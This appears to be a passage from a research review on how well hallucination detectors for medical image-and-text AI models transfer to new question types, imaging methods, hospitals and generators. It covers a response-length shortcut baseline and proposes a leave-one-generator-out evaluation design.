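MirageCheck cut false acceptance by more than 30 percentage points on both PMC-VQA and MedXpert-QA. On PMC-VQA, most of the answers it rejected were wrong. On MedXpert-QA, which has expert-level questions, it rejected more answers but became hardly better at telling right from wrong, and accepted both at almost the same rate. A trained detector could do the same on an unfamiliar type of question, so a low false acceptance rate there is evidence of transfer only if the detector still accepts most right answers.

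How a question presents an error also matters. Cao and Peng (2026), in *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination Across 5 Modalities*, gave ten models 1,000 questions, divided equally among four kinds: ordinary questions, questions paired with an image from an unrelated imaging method, questions that rested on a false assumption, and questions that openly suggested a false clinical claim.

| Kind of question | Average accuracy of ten models | Qwen3-VL-8B, the best overall |
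|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.3% | 62.8% |
| Wrong imaging method | 64.8% | 98.8% |
| False assumption | 45.9% | 92.0% |
| Open false suggestion | 15.8% | 38.0% |

Cao and Peng tested models that answer questions, not detectors, but the last three kinds all require the model to detect that something is wrong. Qwen3-VL-8B nearly always detected a false assumption but usually accepted an open suggestion. A detector's task resembles the open suggestion, because the generator's answer states a claim directly. Training on false assumptions alone, such as the counterfactual questions in Med-HallMark, might therefore prepare a detector poorly for checking answers.

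Some of the lowest scores probably have a simpler cause. For example, LLaVA-Med scored zero on the 250 questions that contain a false assumption, perhaps because it ignored the answer format or never chose the option that rejects the question.

### Between imaging methods

The same benchmark covers five imaging methods. Average accuracy was 48.3 percent for MRI, 45.8 for CT, 45.2 for chest X-rays, 42.6 for electrocardiograms (plots of the heart's electrical activity) and 40.4 for pathology images. Accuracy therefore varied by about eight points between imaging methods, much less than the 49 points between kinds of question.

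Even this range depends partly on the mix of questions. Only 31 of the 197 electrocardiogram questions contained an open false suggestion, compared with 57 of the 194 pathology questions. If accuracy depended only on the kind of question, models would score about 48 percent on electrocardiogram questions and about 43 percent on pathology questions. By this rough correction, models did worst on electrocardiograms, where they scored nearly six points below the expected score, compared with about two points below on pathology.

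The clearest result on how trained checkers handle a change of imaging method again comes from GREEN. Liao and colleagues also applied it to 100 of HuatuoGPT-Vision's answers about pathology images, and the share it evaluated correctly fell from 93 to 76 percent. With 100 answers in each group, the 95 percent confidence interval for the fall is about 7 to 27 percentage points.

GREEN's radiology training explains only part of this fall, because pathology answers seem to be harder to evaluate in general. Liao and colleagues propose ALFA instead, a labelling method in which the general language model DeepSeek-V3 splits each answer into single claims and matches them to the reference. ALFA's accuracy also fell, from 99 to 93 percent. GREEN's accuracy fell about 11 points more than ALFA's, and this difference is a better estimate of the effect of GREEN's specialisation than its total fall. Liao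 and colleagues carried out the manual inspection themselves, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

GREEN had the reference answer in both tests. A detector without a reference answer would also have to interpret the unfamiliar image, so its performance would probably drop more.

A specialised model may also fail to recognise that an image is unfamiliar. In *MedVH*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on chest X-ray tasks, then replaced some images with unrelated ones, such as retinal photographs or pictures of cells. Models fine-tuned on medical data did well on the standard tasks but often answered confidently when the image was wrong. CheXagent, a chest X-ray model, was the most accurate when image and question matched, while the general model GPT-4V was better at rejecting mismatched images. A detector fine-tuned only on chest X-rays could likewise return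 a confident verdict on a type of scan it has never seen. Its developers could easily test this by giving it the wrong kind of image and checking whether its risk scores rise.

### New hospitals and new generators

A detector can perform differently at another hospital, even with the same scanner, because the patients differ. Wang and Li grouped their 856 chest X-rays by the number of abnormal findings. Gemini 3 Flash made errors in 89.1 percent of its outputs on normal X-rays and in 67 to 69 percent on abnormal ones. Qwen2-VL made errors in 43.4 percent on normal X-rays and in 85 to 95 percent on abnormal ones. Gemini 3 Flash would therefore look much worse than Qwen2-VL in a screening clinic, where most X-rays are normal, and much better in an intensive care unit. If a detector were tuned to catch one model's typical errors in one of these settings, the mix of errors would be different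 in the other.

Errors on normal X-rays were also more often serious, with 51.9 percent in the most dangerous category, compared with 27.4 to 43.8 percent of errors on abnormal ones. This makes sense because any disease reported on a normal image is invented and could lead to needless treatment. But as a share of all outputs, severe errors were most common on normal X-rays for only one of the six models, Gemini 3 Flash. All the images came from one hospital, so the study shows the effect of a different mix of patients but not of different equipment or reporting habits.

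Reporting habits most affect detectors trained on radiologists' reports. At a hospital where radiologists write very short reports, as in the Seoul emergency study, many true findings would be missing from the reports, and ReXTrust's labelling method would count them as hallucinations. A ReXTrust trained there would learn to treat such findings as false. The original version, tested against that hospital's reports, would seem to perform badly even if it classified the findings correctly.

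A detector that uses the generator's hidden states, such as ReXTrust, needs retraining for each new generator. With the same generator, it could run unchanged on another hospital's scans, or on answers to questions instead of reports. It might keep working there if it had learned to recognise conflicts between the image and the text. If it had instead learned that this generator is often wrong about the position of tubes, it would be useful only where tubes are common and the generator still gets their position wrong. Hardy and colleagues tested ReXTrust on a single collection of X-rays, so their results cannot show which of these it learned.

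Detectors that read only text and images are easy to apply to a new generator. The fact-checking model's results over seven generators are the most encouraging so far, although they are only averages. MediHallDetector was trained on LLaVA-Med's mistakes and then labelled those of three other models, so in a sense it did transfer, but it was given the reference answer.

### Response length as a baseline

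A detector can score well without learning anything about medicine by relying on a shortcut, an easily recognised feature of the output that tends to accompany errors. In one of Gu and colleagues' tasks, the right answer was always "None of the above". The general model LLaVA did well on it because it tended to choose that option, which would not help when another option was correct.

Wang and Li found a much more general shortcut, the length of the response. Across six models and three types of request, responses with errors averaged 1,297 characters, and those without averaged 402. Length alone, used as a risk score, gave an AUROC of 0.782 overall and up to 0.908 for single models. Flagging responses longer than 745 characters, a little over 100 words, caught 68.7 percent of those with errors and passed 89.3 percent of those without.

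Longer responses are more likely to contain an error, even when the generator is equally accurate on each claim. If each claim independently has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, a response with three claims has a 14 percent chance of containing an error, and one with 20 claims has a 64 percent chance. Length can therefore predict whether a response contains an error, but not which claim a radiologist should check.

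In this study, the length of an answer also indicates which kind of request the model was given. The model was asked to describe the whole X-ray, list possible diagnoses, or say whether one named finding was present. Answers to the third request were short and usually right, while answers to the other two were long and almost always contained an error. The table shows how well length predicted errors within each type of request.

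| Request | Average share of outputs with an error | AUROC of length |
|---|---|---|
| Is this finding present? | 33% | 0.449 |
| Describe all findings | 87% | 0.645 |
| Give possible diagnoses | 95% | 0.789 |
| All three together | 72% | 0.782 |

Among the yes-or-no answers, length was slightly worse than chance. It was only moderately useful for descriptions, the task closest to writing a report.

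An even simpler rule, passing every yes-or-no answer and flagging everything else, would have done better than length on the whole set. The published error rates imply that this rule would catch about 85 percent of the outputs with errors and pass about 79 percent of those without, for an AUROC of 0.82, without reading the output. For InternVL2, the model for which length reached 0.908, the same rule gives about 0.90.

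(Wang and Li also report an AUROC of 0.843 for a logistic model based only on length. Such a model should rank outputs in the same order as length itself, so this figure and the 0.782 probably come from different sets of outputs.)

A trained detector has to beat these rules before its score is evidence of medical ability. A detector with an AUROC of 0.80 on this mixture would do worse than a rule that looks only at the request. Detectors that judge single findings, such as ReXTrust, cannot use the length of the whole report in the same way, but they can learn which kinds of finding are usually wrong. A suitable baseline for them would be the generator's past error rate for each kind of finding.

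Beating a shortcut matters for transfer because a shortcut can fail when circumstances change. One of Wang and Li's six models, BiomedCLIP, picks findings from a fixed list instead of writing prose. Its X-ray descriptions averaged 128 characters, and 79.1 percent of them contained an error. The 745-character threshold would pass nearly all of them.

The length rule would also fail on the report generators in the Seoul study. It would flag most of MedGemma's long reports and pass most of MAIRA-2's short ones, although MAIRA-2 hallucinated about three times as often. A hospital could cause the same failure by asking its existing generator for shorter reports.

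Test designers can remove this shortcut by pairing each wrong output with a correct one of the same length and type, much as the LingSante team did in its training data.

Wang and Li also used agreement among the six models to check findings, another alternative to training a detector. Their starting rule accepted a finding if any of the six models reported it. This rule accepted 32.9 percent of absent findings and missed 12.4 percent of present ones. Weighting each model by its past precision on each finding reduced the share of absent findings accepted to 5.0 percent, a fall of 84.8 percent, but raised the share of present findings missed to 51.9 percent. The fall looks large partly because the starting rule combines the false findings of all six models, and no hospital would use such a rule.

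The weights are also a form of training, even though the models themselves stay the same, because they reflect how these six models performed on X-rays from one hospital. A new generator would have no record from which to calculate a weight, and the old weights might be wrong for another group of patients. Accuracy fell only slightly when Wang and Li used different patients for weighting and testing, but the method still needs to be tested at a second hospital.

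### The claim that trained detectors fail on unseen data

Liao and colleagues cite four papers for their claim that trained detectors "often fail to generalize to unseen scenarios". Two are about general vision-language models, and the other two are the papers on MediHallDetector and ReXTrust.

Neither medical paper measured such a failure. A detector that has not been tested on new data may well fail on it, but the lack of a test is not evidence that it does. Liao and colleagues did not test a trained detector, since none of the seven methods they compared with UniVRSE is trained on labelled hallucinations.

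Their own results also show that avoiding training does not guarantee steady performance. The table gives UniVRSE's AUROC for two generators.

| Test set | LLaVA-Med | HuatuoGPT-Vision |
|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD (radiology questions) | 0.743 | 0.812 |
| SLAKE (radiology questions) | 0.682 | 0.709 |
| Path-VQA (pathology questions) | 0.662 | 0.629 |
| MIMIC-Diff-VQA (chest X-ray questions) | 0.581 | 0.607 |
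| CheXpertPlus (chest X-ray reports) | 0.625 | 0.617 |
| IU-Xray (chest X-ray reports) | 0.781 | 0.817 |

UniVRSE scored lower on pathology than on VQA-RAD, by 8 points with LLaVA-Med and 18 with HuatuoGPT-Vision. The imaging method cannot fully explain the drop, because scores were even lower on one set of chest X-ray questions, and scores on the two sets of chest X-ray reports differ by 16 to 20 points. The score also depends on which model generated the text. On IU-Xray, UniVRSE scored only 0.631 with MedGemma.

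An untrained method relies on a pattern in the generator's behaviour, such as varying its false answers more than its true ones. The method can lose accuracy on new data because this pattern is stronger for some generators and questions than for others. The claim that trained detectors transfer badly is still plausible, given GREEN's result on pathology, the lower recall on unseen severity words and the doubtful warnings on real hospital reports. But nobody seems to have compared trained and untrained hallucination detectors for medical images on data that was new to both, so it is unknown whether the trained one would lose its advantage.

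### Leaving one group out

A fairly simple experiment could directly measure how well a detector transfers between generators. Researchers would have six models answer the same questions, then label each answer as right or wrong. They would train a detector on five models' answers and test it on the sixth model's answers about new patients, without giving it the reference answers. They would do this six times, leaving out a different model each time.

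The result needs two comparisons. One is with a detector trained on the same number of examples, including some from the sixth model, which shows how much accuracy the detector loses when that model is left out of training. The other is with a rule that uses only answer length and question type. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented).

| Detector | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Balanced accuracy |
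|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the sixth model included | 90% | 25% | 82.5% |
| Trained without it | 85% | 40% | 72.5% |
| Length and question type only | 80% | 50% | 65% |

In this example, the detector loses 10 points on the new generator but still beats the simple rule by 7.5. If its balanced accuracy without the sixth model were also 65 percent, it would have learned nothing useful about errors in general.

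The researchers would have to choose the detector's threshold before seeing the sixth model's answers, because a hospital with a new model has no labelled errors for adjusting it. They should also start the detector from a different network than the sixth model. A detector may be worse at catching errors made by the network it started from, which could make transfer look worse than it is.

The same design works for the other kinds of transfer. Researchers could leave out one of the seven question types, one hospital, or all pathology images, or train on answers and test on reports. They should change one thing at a time. If they move from X-ray reports to pathology questions, they cannot tell which change caused a drop in performance. Warr and colleagues did this on a small scale by leaving certain severity words out of the training data. For a detector based on hidden states, the generator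 has to stay the same, but researchers can still leave out a hospital or a type of question.

Such a test would need only about 320 wrong answers from the held-out group to estimate a false acceptance rate near 30 percent to within 5 points. Jin and colleagues collected 20,394 wrong answers from six models, an average of about 680 per combination of model and dataset, so much of the material for testing on questions already exists. Reports would take more work, because someone has to label every sentence and list the findings that the report omits.
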